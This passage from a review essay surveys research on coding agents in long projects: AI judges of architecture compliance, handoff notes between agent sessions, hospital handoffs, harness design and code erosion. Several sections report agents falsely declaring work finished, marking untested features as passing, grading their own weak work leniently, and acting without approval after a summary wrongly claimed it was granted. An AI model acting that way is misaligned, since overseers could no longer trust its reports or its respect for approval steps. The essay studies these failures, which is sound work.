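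The model Marco-o1 read each decision along with its context, its consequences and some of the project's code. It then judged the code compliant, not compliant, or insufficient to answer the question. Three other models received the same material and Marco-o1's answer, and each gave its own verdict. All four models are small, with 7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It might have been lower if the other three models had not seen Marco-o1's answer.

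Human experts then reviewed a sample of 305 decisions, and a third expert settled disagreements between the first two.

| Model | Role | Overall accuracy | Violations recognised | "Code insufficient" cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | Judge | 91.1% | 87.6% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-NeMo | Validator | 85.2% | 76.9% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3 | Validator | 90.4% | 92.3% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Validator | 82.9% | 84.6% | 91.8% |

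The published rates imply that the sample contained 179 compliant decisions, 65 violations and 61 decisions that could not be judged from the code. They also imply that Marco-o1 was wrong 27 times, including 20 times when it called a decision compliant and the experts did not. Most of its mistakes would therefore have reassured a team that had reason to look further.

Su and colleagues also classified the 92 decisions in the sample that the models had misjudged.

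| Type of decision | Misjudged cases | Share of the 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and deployment | 39 | 42.4% |
| Principles and intentions | 24 | 26.1% |
| Interaction between systems and modules | 16 | 17.4% |
| Complicated logic or conditions | 9 | 9.8% |
| Dependent on context, such as behaviour at run time | 4 | 4.3% |

These figures are each type's share of the errors, not the models' accuracy on each type. Su and colleagues do not report how many decisions of each type the sample contained, so the models may have failed on a small or large share of the decisions about interaction. The researchers report that with these decisions, the models struggled with multi-step workflows and with inferring where one component's responsibility ended and another's began.

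The models also saw very little of the code. Some repositories were too large for a context window, so a search program compared the text of each decision with the code and, by default, gave them only the five most similar snippets. Five 50-line snippets would cover less than 1 percent of even the smallest repository in the study.

Five snippets may be enough to check a decision about a single module. If a record calls for a certain logging library, one snippet that uses it is decent evidence. But to confirm that a request passes through five services in the right order, a model needs at least one snippet from each, and the search may return all five from the service whose wording is closest to the record. ADR 12 is even harder to check because it requires that no file outside service five open that service's storage. Five snippets cannot establish that, and the search may miss a line that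 breaks the rule if it shares few words with the decision.

The search can also cause false alarms. The researchers told the models to answer "not compliant" if the snippets contained no trace of a decision, even though a team might have carried it out in a file that the search missed. The human review does not fully correct for either error, because the experts worked from the same input as the models. The 91 percent therefore measures Marco-o1's accuracy on the snippets it received, and its accuracy on whole repositories could be lower.

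Su and colleagues think better retrieval might help more than better prompts, and suggest combining language models with static analysis, which examines code without running it. A coding agent that can search the repository would also not be limited to five snippets. An ordinary import checker already reads every file, so it could check a rule like ADR 12.

### Correct paths and broken rules

Ghimire and Damian examined 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects. They tested whether the files' contents were true, but not whether such files improve agents' work. They checked two kinds of statement: path claims, which say where a file or folder is, and dependency rules like the one derived from ADR 12.

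The files contained 41,090 path claims, and the checker could not find 5.3 percent of the paths. A human review of a sample showed that fewer than half of the missing paths were real errors, since many were examples or did not refer to the repository. The researchers estimated a true error rate of 2.2 percent, similar to the 3.5 percent for READMEs, the introductory files that projects write for people.

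They then traced 44,732 initially correct path claims for a median of 1.7 months. Of these, 1,151 became stale because someone had moved or deleted the file or folder. Workers corrected or removed 706 of the stale claims (61 percent), mostly in the same commit as the change to the code. The other 445 were still there at the end, a median of 59 days after they had become wrong. Repair was thus most likely while one worker had both the code and the claim in view, which a short-lived worker can manage, and errors tended to stay once that worker had left.

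Dependency rules did worse. The researchers found 357 sentences that stated such rules but could check only 176 of them against the code. Some of the others named a part of the system that matched no folder. Splitting sentences that held several rules and removing duplicates left 184 rules. A language model translated them into checks, a person reviewed each one, and an ordinary program tested the imports.

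The program flagged 51 of the 184 rules as already broken by the code on the day they were written. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of these, or 18 percent of all the rules. Most of the other 18 were false alarms caused by turning a rule's prose into a check that did not match what its author had meant. The program also missed violations of 5 of 40 rules that had seemed to hold, so 18 percent is probably an underestimate.

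Of the 51 rules, 50 still failed the check at the end of the study, while only 4 rules had passed at first and failed later. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. Most of these teams had apparently written down the architecture they wanted and left the old code as it was, rather than drifting from a design they had once followed. One project's file banned imports of a user-interface library because "we are actively removing it", and the number of these imports fell from 132 to 74. Another project banned a standard library for JSON data in its business code, where the checker found 107 such imports both at the start and at the end.

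A strict check would report all 107 existing violations on its first run, and a team could hardly let it block every change until someone had removed them. The team can instead store those violations as a baseline and reject only new ones. In pwndbg, a debugging tool, the number of imports that broke one rule rose from 30 to 31. A pass-or-fail check would fail both times, but a comparison with the baseline would have exposed the new import. The baseline should list the location of each violation as well as the count, because a worker may remove one forbidden import and add another, which leaves the count unchanged.

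Ghimire and Damian also compared commits that showed traces of a coding agent with other commits. After the teams had written their rules, 7,480 commits touched code that the rules covered, and reviewers confirmed that 14 added a new rule break. Agents had helped with 5 of the 14. The break rate was 0.29 percent for agent-assisted commits and 0.16 percent for the others. Within projects, the odds of a break were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a large one. The researchers estimate that a firm answer would need about 54,000 commits. Some agents leave no trace, so the comparison group probably contains agent work too.

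### Violations that stay in the code

Ghimire and Damian cite *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation* (Buckley, Ali and colleagues, 2015) as evidence that teams often leave violations in place. The researchers watched five experienced developers apply reflexion models to commercial systems at four financial firms. The systems ranged from 38,000 to 2.2 million lines of code, and four of the five participants were the architects responsible for them. When the researchers interviewed the participants again four to seven months later, none had removed more than half of the violations, two had removed none, and they had no plans to deal with the rest.

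Only one participant had changed any code. He had written much of the system himself, and the violation he fixed particularly offended him. He accepted another violation and changed the model instead, because the links behind it were widespread and did not harm the architecture's current goals. A single divergent arrow in his session represented 86 links in the code. Another architect raised a violation with his team, who told him they had to bypass the interfaces to avoid hurting performance, so he added the link to his model.

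The participants said that violations stayed because they lacked people for the work, new features had priority, and the violations had become embedded in the system. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate of repair, but they help explain why violations go unrepaired. Most of the violations these architects found stayed, even though the architects knew their systems and had far more standing than a worker with a single ticket. Replacing short-lived workers with a persistent agent would not remove the reasons they gave.

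Changing the model can be the right response, as it may have been in the performance case. But if an architect only adds an arrow to the model, the next comparison will show a convergence and no trace of the departure from the original design. Overwriting the 800 ms baseline causes the same problem. A new decision record that supersedes the old one and gives the performance reason would keep the change visible.

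Buckley and colleagues also describe an earlier study at IBM, where researchers reported violations to a team every four or five months for two years and the team removed none of them. Inconsistencies did decline over a product's life at a company that made checking a standard procedure and had a formal process for removing them. However, that company was building a family of related products and probably had a stronger interest than most in keeping to its design. Ghimire and Damian cite another case in which checks ran in continuous integration and the team fixed the violations before each release.

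A blocking check suits workers who focus only on their current task, because it makes repair part of that task. A worker who adds a forbidden import has to remove it to finish the ticket. Older violations belong to nobody's ticket, and a baseline explicitly permits them. Automatic checks can therefore stop new violations of the rules a project has written in checkable form, but the project has to assign someone to fix the old ones.

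## Handing unfinished work to the next worker

Someone who takes over a part halfway through needs more than a design document, which describes how finished parts should fit together. They also need to know what the previous worker was attempting, what failed, and what nobody has checked yet.

### What passes between two workers

Suppose a worker in the five-service project is adding a cache to service three, so that it can keep copies of customer data instead of requesting the data from service five every time. The worker first sets the cache to keep each copy for ten minutes. A test fails because a customer's new address takes too long to appear. The worker shortens the time to one minute, but the session ends before the test runs again.

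The predecessor knew from an experiment why the code has a 60-second limit, but wrote only "cache half built". The successor finds no explanation for the limit and has to repeat the experiment to learn the reason, perhaps by raising the limit to ten minutes to make the service faster. If the predecessor had also written that the tests passed, the successor would have had to decide whether to believe it.

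*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) presents a way to measure the effect of gaps in what one worker passes to the next. A predecessor works on a task up to a checkpoint. The successor then receives the original task, the files as they stood at the checkpoint, and a "handoff view", which is the part of the predecessor's history that the experimenters choose to pass on. Handoff debt is the extra effort the successor spends because this view is insufficient. The task and files are the same for every view, so apart from chance, any difference in effort comes from the view.

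### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, the research organisation Ought ran a project called Relay, in which volunteers worked on programs one after another. Each programmer worked for ten minutes and then handed over to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. Ought wanted to know whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into self-contained pieces, an idea called factored cognition. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes Relay as an exploratory short-term project to find out how people divide up work when the software does not impose a structure of questions and sub-questions.

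The players shared one document for notes and one code editor. Their problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. The site checks answers automatically. Over 48 hours, 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would be enough for 32 problems.

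One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and said that reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole ten-minute turn in a few cases. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Players developed some useful habits without instruction. They labelled their notes with square brackets and crossed out dead ends so that successors could decide what to skip. On one problem, the document became so messy that several players used their turns to clean it up and write down next steps. This takes up a lot of a ten-minute turn, but a successor who can't get through the notes contributes nothing.

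The longest chain had 41 players, who had to count the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose adjacent digits differ by exactly one. The program used a row of true-or-false values to record which digits had appeared, but one line wrongly entered "false" for a number's first digit. That line was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure.

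The players who inherited the bug could see the faulty code, so the record had preserved everything they needed to find it. But the program was long and complicated, and ten minutes was little time to question someone else's code. A one-line test in the notes from an earlier player might have helped. Only one ten-digit number meets the conditions, 9876543210, and a program that failed to register the leading 9 would presumably have counted none.

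The organisers drew only weak conclusions because they had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone, and their inexperienced players might have learned to divide the work better. A small number of players did most of the work, spread thinly over 40 problems, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The choice of problems, the make-up of the teams and the software could each have contributed to the poor result. Most problems remained unsolved, so nobody knows how long the relay would have needed to finish them.

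### The cost of rediscovery

KC and Budathoki's experiment has the controls that Relay lacked. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems reported in open-source projects. Tests that the agent can't see determine whether it succeeded. Each task would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. The predecessor was always Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model.

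The researchers interrupted it at up to three points per task: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result following an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. This gave 181 handoff points. At each one, three successor models took over under four views, which makes 2,172 runs:

- Repository only: the files and the original task, with no history.
- Raw trace: the complete log of the predecessor's commands, outputs, edits and failed attempts.
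- Summary notes: a free-form account generated from that log.
- Structured notes: a form with fixed fields. A program filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test command, and the predecessor's model added what it had done, what remained uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next.

The table gives the median number of agent events (the agent's actions and the outputs it receives) and the share of runs that ended with the problem solved.

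| View | Median size of first prompt | Qwen successor | Gemma successor | Devstral successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 7,200 characters | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
| Raw trace | 87,000 characters | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
| Summary notes | 9,800 characters | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
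| Structured notes | 10,000 characters | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

Every kind of history reduced the median number of events by 20 to 59 percent. The reductions persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handoffs three times each, and the raw trace still reduced the number of events when Gemma or Devstral was the predecessor.

The gains in solved tasks were less consistent. With either kind of notes, the improvements for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance. The raw trace did better, with gains of 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. However, the researchers made nine such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and only Devstral's gains would remain significant under a strict correction.

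The published rates imply that summary notes gave Devstral 17 more solved runs than the repository alone, but 13 of these came from not spoiling finished work. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the predecessor had already fixed the problem, and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. Devstral ended with a working fix in 47 of those 61 cases with the repository only, and in 60 with summary notes. In the 110 cases where work remained, the notes raised its successes only from 15 to 18, while the raw trace raised them to 27.

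History helped most after a failed test. At that point, a successor with only the files needed a median of 122 events for Qwen and 191 for Devstral, more than at either earlier point. The files contain the predecessor's latest attempt but not the failure that prompted it, just as the 60 seconds in service three appears without an explanation.

### Traces, summaries and fixed fields

A raw trace made the first prompt about twelve times as long as the repository-only prompt, and yet it cut total prompt tokens by 50 to 59 percent. The explanation lies in how agents work. At each step the model processes its instructions and its whole working history again, so an agent that starts with P tokens, adds *a* tokens per step and takes *n* steps processes in total

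n·P + a·n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a successor that explores for a long time repeatedly reprocesses its early discoveries.

Suppose a successor starts with a 2,000-token prompt and takes 50 steps, each of which adds 1,250 tokens and processes the whole context again. It processes about 1.63 million tokens in total. Another successor starts with a trace that brings its first prompt to 22,000 tokens, but it needs only 20 steps, so it processes about 680,000. These totals roughly match the Qwen successor's measured medians of 1.63 million without the trace and 811,000 with it. In this example, the trace reduces the total as long as it cuts the number of steps from 50 to 36 or fewer.

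A trace that saves no steps therefore only adds cost. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case in another experiment with coding agents. The experiment switched between a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, over 58,000 agent runs. The second model always kept the files the first had edited. The percentages below show how much of the quality gap between the two models each handoff recovered, where 0 means no better than the weaker model alone and 100 means as good as the stronger one.

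| Switch | Full trace | Predecessor's summary | Files only | Steps and cost per task, full trace | Steps and cost per task, files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 47% | 60% | 64% | 74 steps, $1.61 | 74 steps, $0.81 |
| Luna to Sol | 36% | 40% | 84% | 17 steps, $0.36 | 25 steps, $0.50 |
| Opus to Haiku | 50% | 56% | 28% | 58 steps, $0.51 | 79 steps, $0.59 |
| Sol to Luna | 79% | 72% | 53% | 16 steps, $0.41 | 24 steps, $0.43 |

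The trace made the work cheaper in the three cases where it saved steps. When Haiku handed over to Opus, the trace saved no steps and the cost doubled.

Weaker successors produced better work when they had a stronger model's history, while stronger successors produced better work when they didn't see the weaker model's reasoning. These results fit Ganz and colleagues' earlier suspicion that a strong model might become anchored to its predecessor's mistakes. In the Claude pair, Opus did better still when it started again without Haiku's files as well. That solved 79.2 percent of the tasks for $0.90, including the cost of the abandoned work, compared with 69.2 percent for $1.61 with the full trace.

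KC and Budathoki's results are compatible with this pattern. Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks without any history, gained the most from Qwen's history. But none of their three main pairings had a successor much stronger than its predecessor, so their finding that successors solve the most tasks when given the raw trace may not extend to that case.

In *Handoff Debt*, summaries and structured notes performed about equally well overall, but results varied by task. In one task, only the structured notes led to a solution, because they named the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the existing fix. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed with them but succeeded with either the free-form summary or the raw trace. In a third, only the raw trace led to a solution. A fixed form makes the writer address each field,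 but information that fits no field may be lost.

Passing on full traces is less practical in a long project than in a single handoff, because the tenth worker would receive nine of them. Notes stay short, but *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that much is lost when each note draws only on the one before it. A reasonable compromise is to hand over a short note and keep the full trace on file, so the next worker can look up the exact command or error message when the note is too vague.

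### Believing the note

KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the handoff as historical notes, not as ground truth, and to verify important claims against the files. When they inspected runs by hand, they still found that some successors trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and continued down an unproductive path. Checking everything wouldn't solve this, because a successor that repeats every test gains little from the note. In the caching example, rerunning one test quickly shows whether the latest change works. Rediscovering the reason for the 60 seconds would take a lot of work, so the successor should probably trust the note on that point.

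Some claims can't be tested against the files. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the summaries that agents write for themselves at compaction. It looked for "unsupported policy", meaning statements about permissions or requirements that contradict the record. For example, an agent might write that it has approval to publish something after the user withdrew it.

To test whether such sentences change what the successor does, the researchers restored the environment to the moment of the handoff and reran the successor four times with each version of the summary. In one case, the successor asked for confirmation in all four runs with the original summary, and did the same when the researchers had edited only unrelated sentences. When they rewrote the marked sentences to say that publishing needed no approval, it never asked. Unsupported policy appeared in only a small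 share of summaries, but the successor had only the summary to go by, and one sentence was enough to change what it did.

A handoff note that misstated a limit could do similar damage in the five-service project. If the note wrongly gave the limit for a whole request as 1,200 ms, a successor could correctly measure 1,050 ms and see no problem. It would be safer for the note to point to the design document than to restate the limit.

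### Handovers between hospital shifts

Studies of hospital handoffs have used more direct measures of harm. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) evaluated a programme called I-PASS among residents (doctors in specialist training) on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name stands for the parts of a handoff: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and a synthesis in which the receiver repeats back the main points.

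Besides the form, the programme included a two-hour workshop and role-play practice for residents, feedback from senior doctors who observed their handovers, and a campaign at each hospital to maintain the new practice. The hospitals joined in three waves. At each one, researchers counted errors for six months, allowed six months for the programme's introduction, then counted errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first count. Research nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified them without knowing which period each case came from.

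The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Medication errors and unpreventable harm changed only slightly, which could easily be chance. Better handovers should not affect unpreventable harm, so the lack of a clear change there suggests that the hospitals had not simply become safer in general or started treating healthier children. Residents covered all the required points more often, but handovers took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

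Still, the study compared each hospital only with itself, and the researchers acknowledge that this design can't prove the programme caused the improvement. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. The two doctors initially agreed on about 70 percent of the classifications, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. Written and spoken handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not fall significantly at three of them, and at one of those three the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions.

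Later studies have also found that handovers improved but injuries did not fall. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handovers in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but complication and readmission rates did not change significantly. A randomised trial in six Argentine intensive care units for children found 60.4 preventable injuries per 1,000 patient days both with and without the programme, though the margin of error was wide enough that the programme could have reduced injuries by up to about a quarter. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that hospitals have widely adopted the programme for shift changes, but that whether its use lasts among more experienced doctors needs further study.

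Residents have an advantage over most coding agents because they meet the person taking over. When that person repeats the plan back, the outgoing resident can correct any misunderstanding, which a session that has already ended can't do. A project could do the same by starting the next session a little early, having it restate the task and the next step, and letting the old session correct the restatement before it stops.

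### Known tasks and slow changes

In nearly all of this evidence, the successor continues a task that somebody has already defined. Relay players had a question to answer, and the coding agents had a problem report and tests that would decide whether they had solved it. The studies give good reason to think that a record can save a successor from relearning what a predecessor learned. They provide much less evidence that a successor would notice a problem that nobody had included in the task. *Handoff Debt* had only one handoff per run, so it could not show gradual changes over a series of workers.

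The hospital study comes closer, because a patient can get worse over several shifts. The written handovers it assessed were supposed to include dated vital signs and laboratory results, so that the next doctor could compare today's values with earlier ones, as with the 800 ms baseline. Both appeared more often after the programme, and diagnostic errors, which included delayed diagnoses, became less frequent. But the researchers didn't report how many of those errors involved slow deterioration, and the programme made all its changes at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the dated values in particular.

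Good notes could even make drift harder to notice. A Qwen successor without history needed 99 events, partly because it inspected files and repeated tests that its predecessor had already dealt with. Much of that work is wasted on the immediate task, but in a long project it also lets someone look at the code before reading the predecessor's interpretation. With summary notes, the successor needed only 53 events, and a myopic worker has no reason to use the saved effort to look at the wider project. KC and Budathoki did not measure what successors noticed beyond their task, so this remains a conjecture, but it is plausible because some strong models did better without a weaker model's trace.

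*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) tested something closer to drift, where a plan no longer fits a requirement. Suppose one session plans the cache when the time limit for a request is 1,000 ms. The team then lowers the limit to 900 ms, and a new session inherits the plan. The new session reads the current limit, but the plan is still based on the old one. Software that checks whether the limit has changed since the session read it will find no problem, because the change came earlier.

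In the experiment, this kind of tracking detected all 30 changes when the session that made the plan also carried it out, but missed all 30 after a handoff. It detected all 30 again when the researchers passed on the versions of the requirements that the first session had used.

A small amount of information made the difference, and a program did the comparison, so no successor had to suspect a problem. Each test involved only one revision, though, which is easier to detect than a hundred changes of 2 ms. KC and Budathoki's form has fields for changed files, test results and remaining doubts, but none for the version of the design that the work relies on or for a quantity that spans several modules. The five-service project could add both in two lines: "Planned under version 3 of the design document" and "Complete request 842 ms, originally 800 ms". A program could then check, before the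 next worker starts, whether the design version is current and whether the request time has grown more than permitted.

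## Long projects run by agents with memory files

In a project of hundreds of sessions, each session's agent has to read the same files, leave them in order, and stop at a point where the next agent can continue. Anthropic and other developers have published routines for this and used them to build some large programs. Researchers have tested parts of these routines under controlled conditions, though mostly on much smaller tasks.

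### A first session that only prepares

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares coding agents to engineers who work in shifts. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools, starts its sessions and decides what text it receives. Anthropic's harness gives the first session, the "initializer", a different prompt from all the others. Instead of building features, it turns the user's request into files for its successors:

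- `feature_list.json` lists everything the finished program must do, with every item marked as failing.
- `init.sh` is a script that starts the program and runs basic tests.
- `claude-progress.txt` is a log in which each session notes what it has done.

For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list contained more than 200 features, according to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*. Each later session then works through the same steps:

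1. Read the progress file and the change history.
2. Run the script to check that the program still works.
3. Choose one feature that is still marked as failing, and build it.
4. Test the feature and mark it as passing.
5. Commit the change and update the progress file.

The list addresses a common failure in which later sessions saw how much code already existed and wrongly declared the whole project finished. According to a summary of Anthropic's post, agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. For example, they ran tests on small pieces of code while the user interface was broken.

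A feature list is better suited to building a program than to detecting drift. In the five-service project, the item "a complete request finishes within 1,000 ms" would pass in an early session, and the agent would have no reason to choose it again in a later one. Every session runs the start-up script, so that is a better place to compare the request time with the original 800 ms. But the agent in the first session would have to think of adding this comparison while nothing was slow.

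### Planner, builder and evaluator

Anthropic later divided the work among three agents, a design InfoQ covered in April 2026. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator implements one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would and grades the result.

The agents communicate through files. Before each stretch of work, called a sprint, the builder writes down what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree. In one project, the agreement for a single sprint contained 27 criteria. The evaluator also grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the builder receives a report of what went wrong.

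Anthropic separated the two roles because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. The evaluator was also lenient at first. It found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. An engineer had to read its logs and correct its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

The engineer gave a single agent and the three-agent system the same one-sentence request to build a program for making 2D games. The single agent's program looked good at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The connection between the characters' definitions and the code that runs the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although one level contained a wall the player could not get past. The planner had also expanded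 the request into 16 features, so this one comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed.

An evaluator that uses the whole program can catch a broken connection between modules, which tests of the individual modules might miss. It will probably catch slow drift only if someone has given it a suitable criterion, and a criterion with a fixed threshold has the same weakness as the 250 ms tests.

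### Fresh starts, summaries and outdated assumptions

Instead of compacting a full context window, a harness can clear it and start a fresh agent from a handoff file. Anthropic at first needed these fresh starts because its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up work prematurely as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Fresh starts fixed this when compaction alone did not, but they made the harness slower and more complicated and used more tokens.

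The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely lost the habit, so the engineers let it work in one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the fresh starts had become "dead weight". The company concludes that every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do by itself, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the work. The builder then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important gaps. For example, users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the specification called for this.

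The engineer had first tried a more drastic simplification, which performed worse and made it hard to tell which parts of the harness mattered. Removing one part at a time and checking the result worked better. This is a sensible way to test which parts help within a four-hour run, but it could mislead a team about slow drift. A check on total time would make no difference during the first 20 changes to the five services, so a team relying on a short trial would see no reason to keep it.

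Either way, the agent continues without a full memory of the project. The hosted service described in *Scaling Managed Agents* therefore keeps a complete log of events outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new copy can read the log and resume from the last event. An agent can also fetch part of the log, such as the events just before a certain action, so it is less important for a summary to contain everything. However, the agent still needs some reason to check the log.

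### Code that gets worse as features are added

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own programs. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total, between three and eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and adds to its existing code. In one problem, it first builds a search tool for Python code, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and finally for Go, Rust and Java. If it builds the first version around Python alone, each new language requires more rewriting.

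None of the 15 models tested passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all tests at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. Later checkpoints still include the tests for earlier requirements, so one early mistake can make all later checkpoints count as failures.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", the tendency of a program's complexity to collect in a few complicated functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every decision it contains. Each function then has a mass of

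complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10.

Suppose a program has ten simple functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 5, and one larger function with 25 lines and a complexity of 12. The simple functions have a mass of 5 × 4 = 20 each, the larger one has 12 × 5 = 60, and erosion is 60/260, or 23 percent. In the next session, the agent has to add eight decisions in 24 lines. It could pass the same tests either by adding them to the large function, which raises that function's mass to 20 × 7 = 140 and erosion to 41 percent, or by dividing them between two new functions, which lowers erosion to about 20 percent.

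Erosion rose in 77 percent of the trajectories, each of which is one agent's path through one problem. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function started with 38 lines and a complexity of 13. After eight checkpoints, it had 240 lines, a complexity of 92, and almost 18 times its original mass. By then the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and Opus 4.7 had not moved the repeated code into a shared function in any session.

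As with the five services, small additions accumulate while each session concentrates on its own feature. But erosion is calculated from single functions, so it does not measure cross-module drift directly. A program made entirely of simple functions could still gain more and more links between its modules.

It is also unclear how much harm erosion does. Its correlation was −0.02 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.17 with its cost. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.21 and 0.50. The study does not show that eroded code made the agents fail, though eight checkpoints may be too few for the harm to appear.

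Erosion averaged 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub, half the 0.68 in the agents' programs. It rose in 53 percent of the GitHub projects with enough history to compare, and by 0.005 per checkpoint, compared with 0.026 in the agents' programs. These rates are only roughly comparable, because each GitHub checkpoint was one of up to 30 commits sampled from a project's history, while each agent checkpoint was a complete new requirement.

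### Guidance that lowers the level but not the rate

Orlanski and colleagues then tried two sets of written guidance with three of the models. One was a list of bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions, deep nesting and unnecessary checks. The other was an instruction to plan before coding and to refactor afterwards, which means improving the code's structure without changing what it does. The table shows the average erosion over all checkpoints.

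| Model | Task only | Habits to avoid | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The guidance produced much cleaner code from the start, but the code still got worse with each requirement, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The only exception was GPT 5.4 with the list of habits, whose code improved from start to end. The guidance also raised costs by about 12 percent. The share of checkpoints at which all tests passed fell by 2.4 percentage points with the list of habits and by 3.6 with planning.

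If the decline continued at 1.3 points per checkpoint, the 22 points that GPT 5.3 Codex gained from the list would be gone after about 17 checkpoints. That is more than twice the length of the benchmark's longest problems, which have eight checkpoints, but only a small part of a project with hundreds of sessions.

The wording may have played a part, because in later checkpoints the prompt with the list of habits told the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which could have discouraged it from repairing old code. But the planning prompt asked for refactoring every time, and it did not stop the decline either.

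Both prompts gave the agents rules, but the researchers withheld the erosion scores, so the agents had no baseline. An agent could be told to avoid large functions without learning that the main function had doubled in size since the second checkpoint. The experiment did not test whether providing the earlier scores in each session would have slowed the decline.

The study also doesn't show whether a persistent agent would have done better, because the researchers did not test an agent that kept its context throughout. At each checkpoint, the agent started in a fresh environment with the new requirement and the existing working directory, but without the earlier conversation. It could have left notes in the directory for later sessions, but the prompts didn't ask it to. The experiment therefore shows how code can deteriorate when a series of agents work on it with few records and no memory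 of earlier sessions, but not how much of the decline better records or a longer memory would prevent.

### Context files and the success of single tasks

Projects usually give agents this kind of guidance through context files, but even an accurate file may not help an agent complete its task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 smaller, less familiar ones. The smaller projects' developers had added context files, and the researchers also had the agents generate their own.

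Context files written by the agents lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The agents' files raised the average cost by 20 and 23 percent, and the developers' files by up to 19 percent.

Most of the files gave an overview of the project, but this did not help agents find the relevant code in fewer steps. Agents did follow the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost.

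This tendency to follow instructions may matter more for detecting drift than the success rate does. If a context file told agents to time a complete request before every commit, they would probably do it. A benchmark of single tasks would show only the extra work, because the benefit would go to whoever was working on the project a hundred changes later.

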